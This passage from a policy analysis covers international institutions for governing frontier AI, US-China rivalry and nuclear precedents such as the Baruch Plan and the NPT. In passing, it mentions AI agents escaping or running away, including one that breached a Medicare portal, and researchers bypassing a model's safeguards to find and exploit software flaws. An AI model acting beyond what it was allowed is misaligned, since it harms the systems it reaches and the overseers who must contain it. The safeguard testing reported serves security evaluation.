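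The Dialogue next meets in New York in May 2027, when the Panel's first full annual report should be ready, according to CADE, a project on civil society and digital policy. Governments could use the meeting to agree on what counts as a serious AI incident, or to ask the Panel which tests best reveal dangerous capabilities. They could not adopt binding limits there. The General Assembly created both bodies by resolution, so a majority of states could later widen their mandates without a new treaty, though a resolution would still not oblige an American or Chinese company to cooperate.

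### Testing methods, company reports and standards

The national AI safety institutes have more of the technical staff that the Panel lacks. Their network began in November 2024 and changed its name a year later to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain's AI Security Institute lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (UK AISI, 2026).

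The new name drops the word "safety", and the network now focuses on measuring AI systems. This could make it more useful for a treaty, because two governments can't agree on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold if their evaluators test it and get different results. The network has discussed automated testing with companies and researchers, and such testing could help narrow these differences.

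But the network has no treaty, inspectors or right of access to companies. Each institute depends on its own country's laws and on agreements with developers. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the standards agency NIST and has said it will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions (NIST, 2026). China is not a member, but it has a counterpart organisation. Testing a few harmless models jointly with that organisation would be a modest first step.

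The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, collects information directly from companies. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on the Hiroshima Process code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD has invited companies to answer a common questionnaire on how they apply the code. The questions cover risk assessment, security and incident management, among other subjects, and the OECD publishes the answers.

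About 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took part in the first round of the OECD's reporting framework. Readers can compare the companies' answers, but the OECD does not check them against internal records, and a company that declines to answer faces no penalty. The framework could supply the questions for a treaty's annual declarations, but inspectors would have to verify the answers. China isn't an OECD member, so another body would have to run the system for Beijing to accept it.

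Experts from the United States and China already work on technical standards in the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The committee wrote the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and it could also write specifications for a chip register, a tamper-evident log or an incident report.

ISO standards are voluntary, but they can gain legal force. World Trade Organization rules normally require members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, and national laws can cite a standard by name. A standard often takes about three years to write, though, and a compute threshold could be out of date by then. Standards bodies are therefore better suited to specifying measuring equipment and record formats than to setting the threshold, which a smaller political body could revise every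 few months.

### Incident exchange

The IAEA is a useful precedent for sharing warnings as well as for inspections. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. Five months later, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which took effect a month after that. A state whose accident could spread radiation abroad must inform the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, which runs a centre that receives these messages at any hour. States could give an AI body the same role without giving it the power to inspect.

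UN members have also begun to build a network for cyber incidents. Since May 2024, more than 100 governments have named diplomatic and technical contacts in a UN directory. Governments could use the same contacts to warn each other about a runaway AI agent. If American officials had known about OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal, they could have used the directory to reach Australia's cyber authorities instead of leaving the company to find a public inbox. But reporting through the directory is voluntary, and most incidents begin inside companies that are not in it.

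In 2025 the OECD published a common format for AI incident reports, with 29 items covering details such as the harm, the system and the people affected. The American-Chinese channel could adopt much of this format without involving the OECD. The two governments would still have to add the technical details that help a victim block an agent, and to decide when a warning becomes compulsory.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

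The newest treaty-based body is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and will host in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Viet Nam signed on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. WAICO had 38 founding members by November.

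WAICO is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes. António Guterres still attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of a 2023 Chinese initiative and said that every nation needs a seat at the table.

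Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, describes the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO's purposes include wider access to AI and joint work on its risks, but cover only civilian AI. It is meant to match countries that need AI with suppliers, build skills, coordinate rules and technical standards, and encourage open-source development. Its listed functions do not include inspecting data centres, ruling on violations or punishing members.

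WAICO will have a Secretariat and a Council of its member states. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can pass a decision. With all 38 founders as members, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 of them could pass a decision. China would have no formal veto, but it hosts the organisation and has by far the largest AI industry among the founders whose names are known.

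The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, according to the decision published by Xinhua, and three days later the foreign ministry said that China was the first to ratify. Two more ratifications would bring WAICO into existence. Magliveras warns that it could begin with very few members. With three members, two would make a quorum, and one vote could carry a decision if the other state present abstained.

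WAICO's funding could raise questions about its independence. Members will pay on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. WAICO can also earn revenue from joint projects and, if the Council approves, may accept money from companies, individuals and other governments. A developer might therefore help fund an organisation that was shaping the rules for its products. The agreement forbids contributions that would distort WAICO's purposes, but the Council will have to decide what counts as distortion.

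WAICO is well placed to share benefits, since Xinhua reports that China wants it to focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. Magliveras thinks it might also produce binding rules for its members and influence the UN's discussions. Binding rules seem a remote possibility while WAICO's tasks are mainly to coordinate and build consensus. It has some reach across political lines, because Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa also signed the Call for Control, and Kenya belongs to the network of AI institutes. But the United States is not a member and is unlikely to trust an organisation based in Shanghai as an inspector.

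### Judging violations and enforcing the treaty

A technical finding does not settle whether a state has broken a treaty. Inspectors may establish that 2,000 chips are missing, and the accused government may blame poor records. The INF Treaty left such disputes to the two parties, and the IAEA gives them to its Board. A court would be more independent, but the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States ended its general acceptance in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given its own.

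An AI treaty between the two countries might have a panel of technical experts, some from other countries, publish what happened and how certain the panel is of its findings. The two governments would then negotiate over whether it was a violation. Neither would have to admit fault, but a false denial would be riskier, and other countries could use the findings when deciding whether to withhold chips or restrict trade.

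The UN Security Council has the strongest enforcement powers on paper. It can declare a threat to peace, impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and authorise force. These decisions need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The UN Charter requires a state involved in a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force, so the United States or China could veto a penalty against itself.

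The General Assembly has met to debate every veto since 2022. These debates cause some embarrassment for the state that cast the veto, but the Assembly cannot overturn it. The Security Council could still enforce an AI treaty against a smaller state if all five permanent members agreed, much as it sanctioned Iran in 2006.

The Security Council can also bind all states without a treaty. Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004, requires all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors. A similar resolution could require states to protect the most dangerous AI models from theft and to criminalise their transfer to such groups. Scott Bessent has named keeping these models from non-state actors as an American aim in the talks with China, and such a resolution would not limit either government's own AI development.

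Such a resolution would have a narrow purpose, and poorer countries would need help to carry it out. Open-weight models would also be a difficult case because they are already public. But the Council already has the legal power to pass it, and all five permanent members could support the aim without accepting inspectors.

Other governments would have to do most of the enforcement against the great powers. The treaty could authorise the penalties these governments impose and specify when the penalties must end, so that they would not need the Security Council's permission for ordinary measures such as chip restrictions.

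### Three ways to divide the work

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) proposes four bodies. A commission would build scientific consensus. A governance organisation would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A collaborative would develop AI or obtain access to it for countries that lack it. A safety project would give researchers computing power and access to advanced models.

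Governments have since built parts of this plan. The UN Panel closely resembles the proposed commission, and WAICO combines some tasks of the proposed governance organisation and collaborative. The network of AI institutes lets researchers compare methods, but there is no shared international laboratory like the proposed safety project. No organisation monitors compliance with limits on frontier AI, because no such limits exist.

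*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil et al., 2024) compares the purpose, powers, governance and non-compliance record of the IAEA, the OPCW, the American-Russian START treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls. Its lessons include the need to balance power between states and to adapt quickly as technology changes. Both needs are harder to meet now that the last START treaty has expired and Washington openly opposes global governance of AI.

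**Extending an existing body** would save the time needed to find a headquarters, agree on staff immunities and write financial rules. It works best when the body's original mandate is wide enough to include the new work. The NPT could use the IAEA, then 11 years old, because the agency's Statute allowed it to inspect nuclear activities at states' request. Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW has a comparable provision for AI. WAICO is in some ways the easiest body to extend, since its mandate covers AI risks and its Council can create subsidiary bodies. Members would still have to agree to inspections, and American objections would remain.

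**Founding a new agency** would let states tailor its mandate, pay scale and voting rules to AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer this option. They would model the agency's relations with industry on the OPCW's and add continuous monitoring like that under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, whose global system is designed to have 337 facilities.

A new agency can take years to start. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. The nuclear test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has not taken effect, because all 44 states listed in it must ratify it, including the United States and China, which have not. A preparatory commission has still built most of the treaty's monitoring system, which detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests.

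An AI treaty could similarly let monitoring begin before it takes full effect. Its ratification rule should fall between WAICO's, which requires any three states, and the test-ban treaty's, which requires 44 named ones. Requiring the United States, China and perhaps two or three countries essential to making advanced chips would cover the states that matter most, though any of them could then delay the treaty by not ratifying it.

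**Linking several bodies** is the quickest option because most of them can keep their present mandates. This is already how the nuclear order works, where the NPT sets out the commitments, the IAEA inspects, a group of supplier countries coordinates export controls, and the Security Council can punish violations. For AI, a company would report an escaped agent to its national regulator, which would warn the affected countries. The network of institutes could turn the failure into a standard test, and the UN Panel could later study whether similar failures are becoming more common.

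A chain like this can break at any point. If the national regulator kept the incident secret, nobody further along would learn of it. Inspectors might also be unable to share confidential findings with the Panel. The bodies also have different members. China belongs to neither the network of institutes nor the OECD, and the United States does not belong to WAICO. A small coordinating office could track each case and ask why a warning had not been passed on, but states would have to give it the authority to do so.

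It would probably be best to link the existing bodies for science, standards and warnings now, and to leave inspection to a new agency once the United States and China accept a limit. That agency could begin with a joint American-Chinese inspectorate and admit staff from other countries later. The two main powers would then control who enters their data centres at first, while the UN bodies would give other governments some influence over decisions and a share of the information. However, if no one trains inspectors or tests equipment before the two powers agree on a limit, the treaty could begin without anyone able to check compliance.

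| Function | Best candidate at present | Mandate | Staff and access | Trust of the main powers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | UN Scientific Panel | Yes, for civilian AI | 40 experts; no right to company data | China supports it; the US voted against its membership | Access to unreleased models |
| Standards | ISO and IEC; the network of AI institutes for testing methods | Yes, but voluntary | Strong technical staff; company access varies | Both powers work in ISO and IEC; China is outside the network | Faster decisions and agreed thresholds |
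| Incident exchange | The American-Chinese channel; the UN's cyber directory | Yes, but no duty to report | Named contacts; few AI specialists | Both powers agreed to the channel | A shared definition and a deadline |
| Inspection | None; the IAEA and OPCW are models | Only for nuclear and chemical activities | Experienced inspectors; no access to data centres as such | Both powers belong to both agencies | A new treaty and AI specialists |
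| Judgment of violations | None; the IAEA's Board is a model | Only for nuclear safeguards | Relies on inspectors' reports | Neither power has accepted outside judgment on AI | Agreed fact-finders and a voting rule |
| Enforcement | Security Council against smaller states; national trade and chip controls against great powers | Yes, binding in the Council's case | Relies on national governments | Each power can veto Council penalties | Penalties authorised in advance |
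| Sharing of benefits | WAICO and UN programmes | Yes, for civilian AI | WAICO is still setting up | China leads WAICO; the US is outside | Reliable funding and access to leading models |

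## Whether AI as a source of national power helps or prevents a new order

Any organization that inspected frontier AI or punished violations would need American and Chinese consent, and each government treats AI as a source of power over the other. That rivalry could prevent a lasting order, or it could produce one if a state got far enough ahead to write rules that others had to accept.

### How orders form

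Robert Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that international rules mostly reflect the interests of the strongest state. That state's advantage shrinks as others adopt its methods and as the cost of keeping order rises. A rising state then wants rules that suit its new strength. Usually a major war decides which state prevails, and the winner writes the next set of rules. For AI, this theory predicts that governments will agree to little of importance until it's clear which state AI has made strongest. War between nuclear powers might leave no state able to write new rules. For one state to set them peacefully, it would need a lead so large that rivals gave up competing.

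In *After Victory* (2001), G. John Ikenberry examined the postwar settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. He argued that a victor that knows its advantage will fade has reason to limit how it uses its power now, in return for weaker states accepting an order that will still favour it later. After 1945 the United States tied itself to its allies through NATO and the new economic institutions, which gave them some say in its decisions. A country leading in AI could offer a similar bargain by giving other countries rights that it couldn't withdraw at will, such as secure access to its models.

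Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) argues that when a dominant state declines, governments often keep the institutions it helped to create, because these are hard to replace and supply information about what other states are doing. The International Monetary Fund, for example, outlived the fixed exchange rates it was founded to manage. A modest body that collected AI incident reports might similarly survive the end of an American lead in AI. The book is weaker at explaining how rivals come to create an institution in the first place.

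Gilpin and Ikenberry both expect the strongest state to take the lead, but they differ on how much it has to give away. The view that the leader in AI will make the new order needs three premises:

1. Better AI performance turns into national power.
2. The lead lasts long enough to settle the rules.
3. Other states consent to rules that the leader writes.

### Whether better models make a stronger state

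A common theory of great powers supports the first premise. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of the theory, that states became dominant through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading industries. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University disputes this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), arguing that adoption matters more than invention when a technology has uses throughout the economy, as electricity does. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) summarises Ding's claim as one about long-run growth, which then determines which nations rise.

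Some cases in Ding's history don't fit the common theory. Germany led the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and to a wide base of trained mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips without overtaking the United States, which was quicker to use computers in the rest of its economy.

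Wider adoption can outweigh better performance. Suppose one country's models raise output by 10% in the firms that use them, but those firms make up only a fifth of the economy. Its total gain is 2%. A rival whose weaker models raise output by 8% gains 4% if firms making up half its economy use them. A few months' lead on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of long-term economic power. Ding thinks the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies, according to The Wire China, so the importance of adoption doesn't make China the likely winner.

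Cyber capability is harder to fit into Ding's theory, because a government doesn't need widespread adoption to attack a rival's power grid. One agency with one very good model could be enough. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. About 50 organisations had access to it, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

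The company's claim about its own product is weak evidence by itself, but the US government has acted as if such capabilities matter for national security. It restricted both Anthropic models and, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Defence against cyberattacks still depends on adoption, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while a country has to get the repair onto the computers of every hospital, bank and power company. So the first premise holds best for espionage and sabotage, where a better model can quickly give a state an advantage, and is much weaker for economic strength. A state's lead in cyber capability can alarm a rival well before it lets that state dictate terms.

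### Whether the lead lasts

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In late 2025 it estimated that open-weight models took about three months on average to match the best closed ones. Both estimates predate the models behind this year's disputes.

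Anthropic's tests in June offer newer but narrower evidence. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find several software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could do both. Even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could produce the demonstration, so the result shows mainly that the task was easy. Anthropic also had an interest in this finding because it wanted the government to lift its restrictions.

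Followers catch up partly through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* says it is almost certain that Chinese laboratories used this method to close much of the gap. Fable 5 automatically limited its performance when it detected repeated attempts to create such a "student model". A leader can further protect its advantage by restricting who may use its models, but each restriction gives foreign customers another reason to seek other suppliers.

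Yang reports that Chinese models handle about two-thirds of the text that OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, processes for users in what it calls the Global South. This probably exaggerates their share of the whole market, because it leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Wide use of its models may still give China influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that Washington had mostly overlooked countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, which might then ignore American complaints about their ties to Chinese technology.

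The two powers' lead over everyone else looks far more durable. They hold most of the world's AI compute and together released 73 leading models in 2024, compared with 13 from the rest of the world, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*.

A seven-month lead is very short compared with the time it takes to negotiate a treaty. The UN General Assembly called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, and governments did not open one for signature until 1968. The American lead could grow if AI systems speed up AI research. Until that happens, the second premise fits a joint American-Chinese order better than a purely American one.

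### Whether power brings consent

The suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 tested the third premise. The company had released them on 9 June. Three days later, it received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using them. *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to respond. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

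Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but called for a transparent process set out in law and criticised the directive for giving no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic then worked with officials on a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for foreign partners.

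Other countries were probably not the target. According to a Times report cited by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, some officials later considered the document behind the alarm misleading because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, thinks the administration used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice, and didn't seriously consider the effect on allies. Allies still have reason to worry, because they have no way of avoiding a cut-off unrelated to their own behaviour, whereas they could negotiate over a deliberate threat.

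Key points out that the immediate damage was small because Fable 5 had been available for only a few days. The political reaction was much larger. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug infrastructure they control (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

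One of the two main responses from governments was to ask for better access. At the G7 summit in Évian that week, leaders discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that sharing the best models was in both sides' "mutual interest", The National (2026) reports. In their joint statement, the leaders promised closer coordination and asked officials to study AI's effects on finance and jobs. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) describes the partners scheme as still under discussion.

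Others wanted to build their own systems. In India, people proposed a $5 billion annual fund (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*). In September, Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha signed a merger agreement. The Canadian and German governments also committed up to C$300 million to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit laboratory, as Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026) reports. This trend began before the shutdown. Canada and Germany had formed a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February (CityNews, 2026, *Canada and Germany sign declaration of intent to grow AI field together*), and the European Commission published its plan for technological sovereignty nine days before the directive.

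Businesses changed their behaviour less than politicians changed their rhetoric. In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's national research centre, says most European companies still put adoption, productivity and performance ahead of full sovereignty. Nolan reports that the Commission's own plan would apply a strong European standard to only about 10% of cloud contracts.

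American power therefore secured continued business, but it didn't persuade allies to let Washington set the rules. Carney, von der Leyen and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, all signed the Call for Control in September, although the administration opposes global governance of AI. Jonathan Iwry of Wharton told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later.

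Ikenberry's theory suggests that allies needed a right to a warning, an explanation and an appeal, and they had none of these. Washington could offer all three and still act immediately in an emergency, provided that a joint panel reviewed each cut-off within days. Without similar protections, the trusted-partners scheme would not be a binding promise, because the president could cancel the partners' exemption overnight, leaving them as exposed as before.

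### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1946 the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb, a much greater lead than it has in AI today, but it still couldn't get the order it proposed. In March a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants, because the group thought inspectors could not adequately police rival national programmes.

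President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN in June. Baruch added penalties for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, once the system of control worked. Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls afterward.

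The first step in either plan would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would open its territory and stop its research while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would give up their bombs before they knew whether anyone else was making them. A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council, and the talks ended without an agreement.

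A better offer might not have succeeded, since Stalin had ordered an urgent programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. American confidence didn't help either. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime project, thought the Soviets might need up to 20 years to build one. They tested a bomb in August 1949, three years after Baruch's speech.

With the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, the United States also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, an ally whose scientists had helped to build the American bomb. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and the two countries resumed close cooperation in 1958. The case supports those who want an independent European AI model, because Britain got better access after showing that it could build a bomb without American help. However, the British program also left one more country with nuclear weapons.

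Several things had changed by the time the NPT opened for signature in July 1968:

- **Neither superpower had to give up a lead.** Each kept its arsenal, and together they had more than 35,000 warheads. The treaty mainly restricted countries that had none.
- **They feared some of the same outcomes.** Both worried about China, which had tested a bomb in 1964, and about further spread. Moscow was especially afraid of a West German bomb.
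- **Washington made a concession.** It dropped a plan for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and mixed crews, which Moscow saw as giving West Germany a share in nuclear weapons.
- **Some of the machinery existed.** The IAEA already had inspectors, although governments had founded it largely to promote civilian nuclear power.

Smaller countries helped shape efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons from the beginning. Ireland proposed such limits at the UN in 1958, and the General Assembly unanimously adopted its resolution three years later. The superpowers supplied most of the treaty text only after that.

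This history fits Gilpin's account only partly. The United States wrote many of the rules for trade and money after the war, but mainly for countries that needed its help. It failed to get the Soviet Union, the one state strong enough to refuse, to accept its rules. Ikenberry's account explains more, because the American offer of restraint depended on Soviet trust that didn't exist. The IAEA's new role fits Keohane's argument that an institution can become useful for purposes its founders didn't emphasise.

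An American proposal to halt frontier AI as soon as inspectors were in place would repeat the problem with Baruch's stages. It would freeze China in second place while American companies kept the better models. It would be fairer for both countries to take the first step at the same time, for example by registering their largest data centres on the same day.

Twenty-two years passed between Baruch's speech and the NPT. In that time, four more countries tested nuclear weapons, and the superpowers came close to war over Cuba. Governments may not have that long to reach an agreement on AI, particularly if dangerous models become cheap to copy.

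### Four ways an order could form

| Path | Condition | Closest precedent | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before anyone wins | Both powers fear losing more than they expect to gain from winning | The Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Trump believes that the United States is far ahead |
| A club that grows | Outsiders lose something they need | The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (1947) | Several clubs exist, but none makes benefits depend on limits to frontier AI |
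| A two-power core that others join | The two rivals share an interest, and others get something in return | The NPT (1968) | A dialogue and an incident channel, but no limits |
| Rules after a disaster | Governments agree on the cause and can still act together | The first convention on safety at sea (1914) | July's break-in led mainly to voluntary measures |

Whether rivals reach an agreement before one of them wins the AI race depends heavily on how confident each is of winning. Suppose a government values winning at 100, losing at −200 and a fair agreement at 0. It will prefer racing to agreeing only if it thinks its chance of winning is above two-thirds. Two rivals can't both have such a chance, since only one can win, but if each believes it has a 70% chance, both will refuse to agree. An accurate public measure of the gap between American and Chinese models could correct such overconfidence,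 although a clear leader might then conclude that it had no need to compromise.

The Outer Space Treaty avoided part of this difficulty because it allowed the space race to continue. Two and a half years before the first Moon landing, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that no country could claim the Moon or put nuclear weapons in orbit. An AI agreement could similarly restrict what a winner may do, perhaps by banning the use of AI to disable another country's nuclear forces or to attack its hospitals and power grids. Such promises would be easier to make than a promise to cap training, but a government that expected a decisive lead would doubt that its rival would keep them.

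Countries join an international club when the benefits of membership outweigh the burden of its rules. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began with 23 members in 1947, and its successor, the World Trade Organization, has more than 160, because members got lower tariffs. Countries already have competing AI clubs to choose from. India has joined the American-led Pax Silica but stayed out of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the Tribune. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes AI governance as fragmented between American, Chinese and European approaches. If the clubs compete for members by offering chips and models with few conditions, they can all grow without making frontier AI safer.

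An order built around the United States and China has the best precedent for cooperation between rivals, and the two governments have taken the first small steps toward one. It depends mainly on a shared interest that holds regardless of who is ahead. Both governments have such an interest in keeping advanced models from terrorists, but they would have one in limiting training only if both came to fear losing control of AI. Other countries would also want something in return for joining, as non-nuclear states got a promise of help with peaceful nuclear technology in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

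Disasters can speed up negotiations when the cause is clear and the remedy is affordable. The *Titanic* sank in April 1912, killing about 1,500 people. By January 1914 governments had agreed on a convention that required lifeboats for everyone, a continuous radio watch on many ships and an ice patrol, though the First World War kept the convention from taking effect as planned. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the UN's scientific panel could not determine whether the cause was careless security or a deeper fault in training, so governments have no agreed remedy. A worse incident might also look like an attack and drive the two powers further apart. Negotiators can prepare by drafting rules now for several kinds of accident.

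These paths can overlap, as they did with the NPT. The Cuban missile crisis made both superpowers more willing to negotiate, they then agreed on a core text, and the treaty's membership grew over the following decades.

### What middle powers could do

In this debate, middle powers are countries that have advanced economies or important industries but cannot match American or Chinese AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match them alone, but that together they can keep some freedom to choose. Leicht is more sceptical about relying on leverage. He argues that if frontier AI proves decisive and Washington remains volatile, a country that wants real sovereignty needs its own frontier system, however expensive. He still prefers access deals and mutual dependence as long as they can work.

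Chip equipment gives middle powers their strongest leverage. The Dutch company ASML relies on Zeiss in Germany for the mirrors in its chip-printing machines, and Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals. Two of the three producers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean, and Taiwan manufactures most of the finished chips. If these countries agreed on a shared register of machines and chips, they could create much of the tracking system that an AI treaty would need.

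Using this leverage against Washington would be much harder. ASML's machines contain American parts, including a light source made in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection. Refusing to supply new machines would slow future chip production without affecting the chips already in data centres.

Energy is useful mainly to countries that can supply a lot of it quickly. The United Arab Emirates became the first international partner in Stargate, the American programme of giant data centres, and Chatham House presents this as alignment from a position of strength. A host country has legal authority over the site and could make registration and inspection a condition of the electricity supply. Several hosts would have to set the same condition, because developers can usually build in another country if one host asks too much.

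Access to markets is a broader source of influence. Europe can require tests before a company sells a model there, and The Tribune argues that competition between American and Chinese suppliers gives India bargaining power. A buyer can credibly threaten to leave only if it has an acceptable alternative. Chinese open-weight models are an alternative for many ordinary tasks. They make a government less dependent on Washington, but they do not make frontier AI easier to control. A long boycott is also unlikely because European companies prefer the best-performing models available.

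Talent is the hardest of these resources for a government to use, because researchers can move. In a 2024 study, the think tank MacroPolo identified leading researchers from papers at a 2022 AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, 37% had earned their first degrees in the United States and 38% in China. Middle powers can't order these people home, but they can fund attractive work. LawZero will spend part of its Canadian and German funding on computing infrastructure and an office in Germany. Such laboratories could also train the independent evaluators and inspectors that a treaty would need.

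Middle powers get more from these resources if they combine them. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) recommends small partnerships built on complementary strengths instead of complete independence, which she considers unattainable. For example, the Netherlands and Japan could contribute equipment controls, Canada energy and researchers, and the EU its market. In return for enforcing a shared chip register, they might ask Washington to notify them before cutting off access and warn them promptly about escaped agents. Each country would have to turn down any separate deal that gave it better access than its partners.

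Canada's nuclear trade offers middle powers an encouraging but limited precedent. In the mid-1970s South Korea wanted to buy a Canadian reactor and had secretly begun working toward a nuclear bomb. Canada insisted that South Korea join the NPT, and it ratified the treaty in April 1975. Canada succeeded partly because the United States was pressing for the same thing. Middle powers are likely to have more success pressing for a chip register or controls on dangerous models, which at least one great power already has reason to want, than for a cap on training that both great powers oppose.
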